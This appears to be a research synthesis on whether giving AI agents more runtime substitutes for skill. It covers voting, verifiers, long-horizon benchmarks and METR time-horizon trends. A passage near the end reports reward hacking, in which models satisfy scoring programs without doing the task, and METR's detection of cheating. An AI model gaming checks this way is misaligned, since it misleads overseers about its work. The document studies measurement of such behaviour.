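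The result of one check can help interpret another. If a check passes only when all its steps are right, a pass certifies every step, but a failure identifies the faulty step only if all the others are already known to be right. As agents exchange results, more claims become certain. But some clusters of claims can remain unresolved no matter how many rounds the agents run, because every check on the cluster involves too many unknowns. The remedy is to add checks that cut across the cluster. An agent that has run out of useful checks gains nothing from running longer. The theory doesn't cover agents that are confidently wrong.

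### When the wrong answer is the most likely one

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose *p*, the chance that a given vote is right, is 0.4 and there is one wrong answer. The right answer then wins 40 percent of the time if voting stops at a lead of one vote, 16 percent at a lead of four and under 2 percent at a lead of ten. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that, with any number of possible answers, if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the probability that the right one loses approaches 1 as the number of votes grows.

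A verifier that can recognise a correct answer reverses this result. With *p* at 0.4, ten attempts include at least one correct answer 99.4 percent of the time, so a model that is usually wrong when it counts votes is almost always right with a verifier and the same amount of computation.

Copies of one model also share training data and blind spots, so their errors aren't independent. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates how this affects voting. If the correlation between votes is γ, *n* votes are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten. Correlation alone only limits how fast voting improves the result. The error rate has a permanent floor if a shared cause sometimes pushes accuracy below one half. If a common misconception does this in 5 percent of cases, even unlimited voting gets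 those cases wrong.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that is much shorter than the million-step Hanoi task but less regular. In it, *n* red and *n* blue pieces face each other in a row, with one empty cell between the two colors, and have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the models were given the strategy in advance.

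OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps, but once *n* reached 12 it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. It typically miscounted a long row of identical pieces and returned a board with one red piece missing. Because the copies kept making the same mistake, adding more votes reinforced the error.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, takes a quick vote first and accepts the answer if all the copies agree. If they disagree, it asks the model to predict eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and throws out predictions that contradict moves it has already accepted. It then combines what these longer predictions imply for the disputed step. The success rates of o4-mini were:

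| Pieces on each side | Moves | One call per step | Voting on each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14 percent | 76 percent | 100 percent |
| 12 | 168 | 0 percent | 16 percent | 56 percent |
| 13 | 195 | 0 percent | 0 percent | 76 percent |

With 13 pieces on each side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting. GPT-5.2's results on a larger puzzle show why the extra tokens helped. The model got the hardest step right half the time when asked about it directly, but every time when it started predicting two moves earlier. It could already do the step, but it needed the earlier start to do it reliably.

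Extra time can sometimes correct a consistent error if the system uses it to try a different route to the same answer. But LEAD can only detect that a step is hard if some of the copies disagree. With 17 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2's copies agreed on wrong answers so often that the researchers had to raise the quick vote to 70 copies per step. It then succeeded 80 percent of the time and used more than 43 million tokens per solution.

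Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different steps. A committee of different models might therefore avoid errors that copies of one model would all repeat. A single weak system running alone can't do this unless it can call on other models or train different ones.

### Bad plans and unknown steps

Both puzzles came with a strategy, so neither experiment shows that extra time can produce one. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models at forks in long tasks, which are choices whose consequences would appear only much later. Accuracy fell as those consequences became more distant. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it by 2.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned most at the forks that required the most later work, and they were least accurate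 there. They apparently detected that these forks were hard, but the information needed to choose wasn't available yet.

An agent with enough time could choose between two approaches by trying both and comparing the results. This works well if a good test can settle each choice before the next one arises. Otherwise the number of combinations to try grows exponentially, as in universal search. Trying both is also harder when actions can't be undone. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that a badly ordered sub-plan can break the steps that depend on it, and that there are fewer ways to recover as the work proceeds.

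To find where such faults begin, Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The fault that led to failure typically appeared 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared in the record before the failure, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's state from just before the fault would have been enough to correct it in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

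Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. It does suggest that many of the failed agents had enough time and information. Wang and colleagues found that an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have caught many of the faults, as could fresh checks of the agent's beliefs against its surroundings. Spending extra time on such checks would be more useful than repeating the plan, though a judge with the same misconception as the agent might overlook the same evidence.

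Running longer helps least when nobody knows how to divide the work into steps. The voting formula needs a list of steps and a fair chance of getting each one right. Meyerson and colleagues consider it an open question whether there are important problems that can't be divided this way, or for which finding the division isn't feasible. A weak system can make many attempts at writing the code that loads the training data, and test each one. But finding a training method that produces a better AI designer is a whole research project, and voting on it would only select the system's most common guess.

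If a system of limited skill can divide part of the work of building a successor into small steps and check them, it can remove random slips from that part given enough time. Extra time alone won't correct a misconception that all its copies share, rescue a plan it can't test, or help with work it can't find a way to divide. Developers can get some idea of what is stopping a system by giving it the same failed step many times. If its wrong answers are scattered and the right one is the most common, a longer run with voting will probably get past that step. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, a longer run will help only if the system finds another approach or an outside check.

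## Experiments that give the same model more time

The most direct way to measure the effect of runtime is to run the same system for different lengths of time and compare the results. Researchers have done this with programs that play a board game and, more recently, with language models that work for up to three days. In the board game, extra time makes up for lower skill at a steady rate, and fairly little is needed. On long projects, language models need much more extra time to make up for lower skill, and some stop improving at a level that stronger models pass quickly.

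### A steady exchange rate in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board until one connects their two sides. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied programs that learned the game with AlphaZero, a method that trains a neural network by having it play against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and the network suggests which ones to explore. The quality of these suggestions depends on training, while the program's running time per move depends on the size of the tree.

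Jones trained about 200 networks and saved copies at many stages of training. On a 9×9 board, he had some of these copies search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Ten times as much training could replace a search about 15 times as large, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, a network with a hundredth of the training needs about 225 times as much search to play equally well. Increasing the search from 1 position to 512 can make up for roughly a 200-fold difference in training.

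Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. The odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws one random number for each unit of computation and the highest number wins. Playing Hex may therefore amount to sampling from a pool of strategies and keeping the best, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

Games are a favourable case for replacing skill with time. The rules of Hex let a program simulate any line of play exactly, with very little computation, and the end of the game shows who won. A player on this board never has more than 81 possible moves, so even a badly trained network has the right move among its options. The designer of an AI system, by contrast, has no complete list of designs, and each test takes substantial computation or time.

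Even in Hex, harder problems quickly require much more training. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven. If that rate continued, a 19×19 board would need about 280 million times as much training as a 9×9 one.

### Larger budgets for language models

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave language models far more tokens than most tests allow. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, which is ten to a thousand times the usual defaults, although some published software tests had already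 allowed much more.

To keep long runs going, the software replaced older text with the model's summary of it whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In half the runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. To avoid loops, the software also ended a run when a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

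On most of the tests, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model couldn't tell which one. These scores therefore show what a model can achieve with the help of a verifier, and they cannot fall as a run gets longer.

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
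| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The budgets grew by very different amounts, so the last column puts the gains on a common scale. Gains on TerminalBench were small only because its budget grew by about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 of its problems. The gain of 12 points amounts to between one and two problems, and it varied a lot from model to model.

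McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a task lets the model use them productively, such as by running code, testing a guess or revising a plan. That would explain the contrast between FrontierMath, where models could write and run programs, and HealthBench, where they had no tools. But software engineering also offers tools and tests, and scores on SWE-Bench Pro still rose little beyond 16 million tokens.

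#### Running out of ideas before tokens

Allowing several answers raised scores on all five tests, including by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback on whether an answer was right made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where later answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it.

Many failed runs ended long before they used up their budget. Among the runs that received feedback and never found a correct answer, about 86 percent on FrontierMath and 99 percent on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, even though the software had marked each one wrong. On TerminalBench the figure was about 61 percent, and the other failed runs used up their tokens.

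The repetition resembles Vinge's tape loop, but it starts after a few attempts instead of a few thousand years. The comparison depends on the second model's judgement of which answers are equivalent, which may be less reliable on some tests than on others.

#### What newer models did with the same budget

If time could fully replace skill, an older model would solve the same problems as a newer one but use more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by separating three kinds of progress: how many problems a model could solve in at least two independent runs, how often it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. They included 71 hacking exercises that AISI had already used to test an overlapping set of ten models.

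Newer models could solve more problems on all six tests in this analysis, and on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, the gains were largest on hard problems. They were also more reliable on every test except HealthBench. Token savings were less consistent and weren't clear on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models therefore mostly solved problems that older ones failed to solve within the budget, rather than solving the same problems faster.

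The two oldest models also levelled off sooner on FrontierMath, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. Older and newer models differed in a similar way on AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested, stopped improving at a low level, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off only after completing most of the steps. The older models might still reach the harder problems with a hundred times as many tokens, but their flat curves give little reason to expect it.

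These results make short tests less reassuring for newer models. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose with the time a skilled human takes to do it. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first.

#### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten independent runs that shared the same number of tokens. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them succeeded. At the largest budgets, the average results were:

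| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1 percent | 78.4 percent | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 percent | 60.6 percent | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 percent | 72.0 percent | 5 million to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 percent | 65.3 percent | 9 million to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 percent | 70.1 percent | 23 million to 30 million |

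(For this comparison, a HealthBench answer passed if it scored above the median.)

On the question-and-answer tests, fresh starts do better than a single run from very small budgets upwards. On the other three, the model works in an environment that keeps its files and results, and a single run does better until there are enough tokens for each of the ten fresh starts to make progress. Three of the newest models did better on FrontierMath with one long run even at the full 10 million tokens.

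Serial runtime thus helps more than the same number of parallel tokens when earlier work remains useful, which is consistent with the theorems on serial depth. The advantage of fresh starts may also shrink in practice, because someone has to pick the right answer from ten. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports a persistent gap between the best of an agent's parallel attempts and the one the agent itself chooses.

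### How scores grow over hours

Tests scored only as right or wrong don't measure partial progress, so other researchers use projects with a continuous score. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 tasks in which an agent receives a working but poor solution and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. In one task, the starting program takes 750 milliseconds to do a calculation that language models rely on, and a human-written reference takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 cut the time to 18 milliseconds in about 40 minutes by measuring and revising the program 44 times.

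In *EdgeBench* (2026), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, machine-checked proofs, software and games. The human effort behind each task averaged 57 hours, according to the team's records. Agents could test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge for a score as often as the rules allowed.

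Single runs on these tasks are irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. On one task, an agent had to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and 27 of them noticeably improved its best score, which rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Averages over many tasks are much smoother and closely follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, as do their extensions to 72 hours.

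#### The growth exponent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, combined results from the two benchmarks, covering ten models and 71 tasks in ten categories. They describe average scores with a logistic power law. It uses odds instead of percentages, so a score of 20 percent becomes 20 to 80, or 0.25. If an agent has a certain score at time *t*₀, then at a later time *t*

odds at *t* = odds at *t*₀ × (*t*/*t*₀)^*κ*.

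The exponent *κ* measures how much an agent gets out of extra time, because each doubling of the time multiplies its odds by 2^*κ*. Suppose four agents all score 20 percent after one hour but have different exponents:

| *κ* | Score after 2 hours | Score after 12 hours | Time needed to reach 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 percent | 75 percent | 4 hours |
| 0.5 | 26 percent | 46 percent | 16 hours |
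| 0.25 | 23 percent | 32 percent | 11 days |
| 0.1 | 21 percent | 24 percent | 120 years |

A one-hour test doesn't distinguish these agents, and a two-hour test barely distinguishes the last two, even though one agent needs an afternoon to reach the target and another needs more than a lifetime.

Zheng and colleagues found that early scores and later growth depend on different abilities. They summarised each model's results on 29 other tests as five numbers, and found that the combination of those numbers that best predicts the early score differs from the one that best predicts growth. In software engineering, for example, results on practical coding tests correlated most closely with the final score, while results on scientific reasoning tests better predicted which models kept improving. On EdgeBench's proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores but later diverged.

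These patterns are tentative because each category included only four or five models. The formula, fitted to the early part of the runs, predicted later averages with a typical error of 2.3 points. Assuming no further progress gave an error of 3.1. Fitting a separate curve to each model, without information about its abilities, gave an error of 2.5, so knowing a model's abilities improved the forecast only slightly.

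#### Fewer models keep improving

Average scores rose throughout the runs, but fewer and fewer models contributed to the gains. On a typical task, 83 percent of models improved their best score in the first interval that Zheng and colleagues measured, compared with 48 percent in the last.

Part of this fall comes from how the time was divided. On EdgeBench, the first interval runs from 2 to 4 hours and doubles the time spent, while the last runs from 10 to 12 hours and adds only a fifth. Under a power law, the last interval should bring much less progress than the first. Some models also made most of their gains early. On AutoLab's system optimization tasks, three of the four models made at least 91 percent of their eventual gains within the first 60 percent of the budget.

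The fall still matters for predictions about very long runs. About half of the models may have stopped improving on any given task even while the average rises, so a rising average doesn't show that every model benefits from more time. Zheng and colleagues tested a rule that stops a run when further progress looks too small to justify continuing. It saved about a third of the time and lowered the score by only 2 to 3 percent.

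### What agents do with the extra time

An agent that runs for longer may not be learning from its earlier work, but only getting more chances to be lucky. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate 2-hour runs scored 36.1. The total time was the same, so the difference of nearly 7 points came from the agent keeping its files, results and experience.

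Memory contributes to this advantage. On 42 tasks, the same model scored 4 to 6 points higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, even though it could save notes and files in both cases.

Xu and colleagues tested 17 models on AutoLab and found that the final score depended more on how persistently an agent measured and revised its work than on the quality of its first attempt. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often stopped after a few attempts, leaving most of their time unused. Other models spent hours reasoning and hardly acted. On one puzzle, Kimi K2.6 took at most 11 actions before reaching the two-hour limit and scored zero in all three runs.

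*Thinking vs. Doing* explains that reasoning for longer before acting can be a poor use of time because it brings in no new information. In the paper's experiments, web-browsing agents succeeded more often when they had more steps in which to explore, backtrack and change their plans. The growth curves for AutoLab and EdgeBench also come from agents that can run experiments, so they are weak evidence about a system that can only think.

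Software that encourages an agent to keep working can help weaker models more than stronger ones. On 25 AutoLab tasks, Xu and colleagues compared their standard setup with one that told agents not to submit their first working solution. The change raised MiMo-V2.5's score by 0.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly. They conclude that trial and error let the weaker models solve what a strong model solves in one pass. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole gain.

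*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for seven models, five of them newer, that were run on AutoLab three times per task. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.24 in average score but 0.12 when each model's best run counted, so three attempts and a verifier to pick the best one removed about half the gap.

However, most of this progress came from familiar methods. Li and colleagues had language models review the best solution each model found for each task, and only 3 of the 252 qualified as new approaches. The rest mainly adapted or combined established techniques. Many useful improvements to an AI system are of that kind, but building a successor that depends on a new idea would require finding one, and these runs of 2 to 12 hours rarely did.

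### When more time makes the result worse

Most of these experiments record the best result so far, which hides any later decline. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models kept their correct answers and the scores didn't change.

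*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) is the standard reference for cases in which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. A more recent paper, *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, reports a related problem in agents, in which the accumulated history of a long run eventually overwhelms an agent's reasoning and makes its behaviour unstable.

Agents can also draw wrong conclusions from their own experience. Li and colleagues found that lessons from earlier in a run usually improved an agent's next solution, but sometimes preserved a mistaken conclusion or kept the agent working on a design with little room for improvement. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.09 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.02. In one AutoLab run, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a fast program but discarded it because it wrongly concluded that the program broke the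 rules.

A system can prevent some of these losses by scoring every version with a reliable verifier and saving the best one, so that bad changes in the last hour don't lower the final result.

### People and agents

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on machine learning research tasks at several time budgets. The humans gained more than the agents from extra hours. METR (2026) still cites this result and believes that, on most tasks today, agents' scores flatten sooner than people's as they spend more, but notes that this could change.

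*UltraHorizon*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, found a similar gap on tasks that require discovering hidden rules through many experiments. The longest runs averaged more than 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls. Human participants scored much higher than the agents, and simply giving the agents a larger budget didn't work.

Human performance is therefore a misleading guide to what an AI system could do with more time. A human researcher who fails in a day may well succeed in a year, partly because they learn a great deal along the way. An agent with the same results after one day may gain much less from the rest of the year.

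The gap may be closing, though. Zhu and colleagues selected 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 had similar first-attempt scores, about 7 points out of 100. Among the leading models, the improvement over the next two hours grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best, so the gain didn't come only from submitting more often.

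### Whether weaker models catch up

Comparing growth exponents can help distinguish time that replaces skill from time that multiplies it. If a weak agent has the same exponent as a strong one but starts lower, it can match any of the strong agent's scores by running a fixed number of times longer. With *κ* at 0.25, an agent with half the strong agent's odds needs 16 times as long, and one with a quarter needs 256 times. If the weak agent also has a lower exponent, the factor grows with the target score, and time mostly multiplies the skill it already has.

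On EdgeBench, time visibly replaced modest differences in skill:

| Model | Average score after 2 hours | Average score after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 |

GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher in 12 hours than Claude Opus 4.8 did in 2, and GLM-5.1's 12-hour score slightly exceeded GPT-5.5's two-hour score. Six times as much running time was enough to make up these differences, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was still 8 points below Claude Opus 4.8's two-hour score after 12 hours.

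Larger differences are much harder to judge. Between 2 and 12 hours, these averages imply exponents of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and the weaker models' exponents aren't consistently lower. At its average rate of growth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 600 hours, or 25 days, to reach Claude Opus 4.8's 12-hour score. But DeepSeek's growth slowed during the run, from an exponent of 0.29 between 2 and 4 hours to 0.13 between 8 and 12. At the later rate, it would need more than a year.

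It might also never get there. The power law in *Long-Horizon Scaling* lets every growing score approach 100 percent eventually. Zhu and colleagues use a similar formula with a ceiling:

*S(t)* = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid/*t*)^*β*).

Here *S*_max is the highest score the model can approach, *t*_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of *S*_max, and *β* controls how steeply the score rises. If a weak model's ceiling is below a strong model's score, no amount of time closes the gap. The two formulas produce similar curves over 12 hours but opposite predictions for ten thousand years. Zhu and colleagues warn that the ceiling describes only the period they measured, so it doesn't prove a permanent limit.

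Within the budgets tested so far, extra time makes up for less skill when two systems are fairly close and a verifier scores their work. Over wider gaps, extra time tends to help the stronger model more. Older models levelled off sooner on FrontierMath, and newer models improved much faster from the same starting point on EdgeBench. Developers therefore can't learn much from a short test about what a long run could achieve. They would also need to measure how fast the system improves, on tasks long enough for that improvement to slow down, and repeat the measurement for each new model.

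## The trend in the length of task AI agents complete

The best-known measurements of AI agents on long tasks compare many models instead of giving one model more time. METR, the research organisation whose data Ord and Zhao analysed, estimates each leading model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) at which the model succeeds half the time. The longest horizon rose from a few minutes to at least several hours in about three years. That rise shows how quickly developers are producing more capable models, but it is much weaker evidence about what any one model could do in a very long run.

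### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon to express AI ability in human terms. METR has since expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model then attempts each task six times, using tools, within a limit on tokens and time. Staff then check whether the limit was too tight and whether the model cheated.

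Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* measures how fast its chances of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero. At the 80 percent horizon, the odds of success are four to one.

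The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that model's horizons on the older set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. These two points imply a *β* of about 0.4, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On the same curve, the model would succeed one time in five on tasks of about 51 hours, but the older set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more to test this.

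Which horizon matters for building a successor depends on whether a verifier can recognise success. If it can, a system that succeeds one time in five can try again, so the longer horizon matters. If nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, even the 80 percent horizon may overstate what the system can do, because a project with ten stages, each with an 80 percent chance of success, would succeed only about one time in ten.

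Trying again also helps less than a 50 percent success rate suggests, because an agent tends to solve the same tasks each time, as repeated runs in METR's data showed. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. But six failures don't prove that an agent can never do a task. An agent with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt would fail six times in a row 74 percent of the time.

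### How fast the horizon has grown

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some well-known models:

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length of task AI agents can complete has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year. When METR introduced its larger set of tasks in January 2026, it calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (95 percent confidence interval of 107 to 161 days), and 89 days since 2024.

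These differences become large in a forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of how coding agents affect the software business, extends the trend to tasks that would take a skilled person a working year of 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the three rates give these dates:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | Early 2030 |
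| 131 days | 6.9 times | Autumn 2028 |
| 89 days | 17 times | Late 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too. According to Lee, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the last date would fall in early 2029 if the true value is 5 hours and in late 2027 if it is 66 hours.

### Why the latest estimates are so uncertain

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to use in locating the limit of its ability. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a few months earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that interval is about five times the bottom, compared with thirteen times for Claude Opus 4.6.

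METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) reports that the newest models complete nearly all the tasks in even the larger set. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This is a serious problem for the argument from limited skill, which depends on an upper limit on what a system can do, because a test that the system nearly passes in full gives only a lower limit.

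METR is also least certain about the lengths of the long tasks. The set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human times for only five and uses estimates for the rest. Changing the tasks can also change the results considerably. The larger set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times affect the results. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models alike moves the trend line up or down without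 changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks appear shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans may not be equally hard for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimates from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have needed less improvement in skill than the graph suggests.

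Cheating could also inflate the estimates. Models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and human reviewers correct the scores before METR fits the curve. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Missed cases matter most among the longest tasks, because there are only 31 of them and wrongly counting one as solved adds about 3 percentage points to that group's success rate.

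### Tasks without a scoring program

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about real work, and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. He quotes several differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real work: programs can score all the tasks, none involve other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. A long project to build an AI system would probably lack most of these advantages.

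METR broadened its tests in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Designing a successor would require many such judgements, including which research direction to pursue.

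Success rates inside AI companies are lower too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's results with figures from real research work. METR's 80 percent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is 4 hours, but agents reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for tasks that were unclear or impossible. Part of the gap exists because the two scales measure different people's time. METR's professionals start without knowing the project, and a specialist may need only a tenth as long. A tenth of 4 hours is 24 minutes, so this explains most of the gap only if specialists are that much faster. The gap is smaller at the 50 percent level, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 46 percent success in October on tasks of two to four hours.

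### What a 12-hour horizon means

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, though people often assume it means the agent can work for 12 hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't limit how long an agent can run, since an agent can spend days on a task it will never finish.

Running an agent with a 12-hour horizon for 24 hours may not let it do 24-hour tasks. The horizon is a point on a curve of success rate against task length, measured within METR's usual limits, and doubling those limits doesn't necessarily move the curve. If the slope is the same as for Claude Opus 4.5, the agent already succeeds on about 40 percent of 24-hour tasks. Extra time might raise that figure if the agent fails because it runs out of tokens or makes slips it could catch, but probably not if it has a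 bad plan that it can't test.

A long run is also not always a long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand copies of an agent could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals new faults, and the next step makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR tries to measure what the first section calls deep work and exclude what it calls wide work.

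The million-step Hanoi run showed that a system can finish work far beyond its usual reach if the work divides into small steps and something corrects the errors. So a developer who measures a 12-hour horizon can't conclude that the system would fail at every thousand-hour project.

### Better steps or longer runs

Newer models could complete longer tasks because each step is better, because they take more steps, or both. METR's observations support the first explanation. Agents finish sooner than people largely because they take fewer actions, often writing a working program on the first try where a person would write and revise it. Ord analyzed the same data and likewise found that newer models make fewer fatal errors for each minute the task would take a person.

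Longer runs also contribute to the trend. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens any agent used to complete a task rose with the time the task takes humans, so a model that stopped after a few thousand tokens could hardly have a 12-hour horizon. The two explanations overlap, because a model can improve an action by thinking longer before it acts. An error rate per minute of human working time doesn't show how many tokens the model used on that part of the task.

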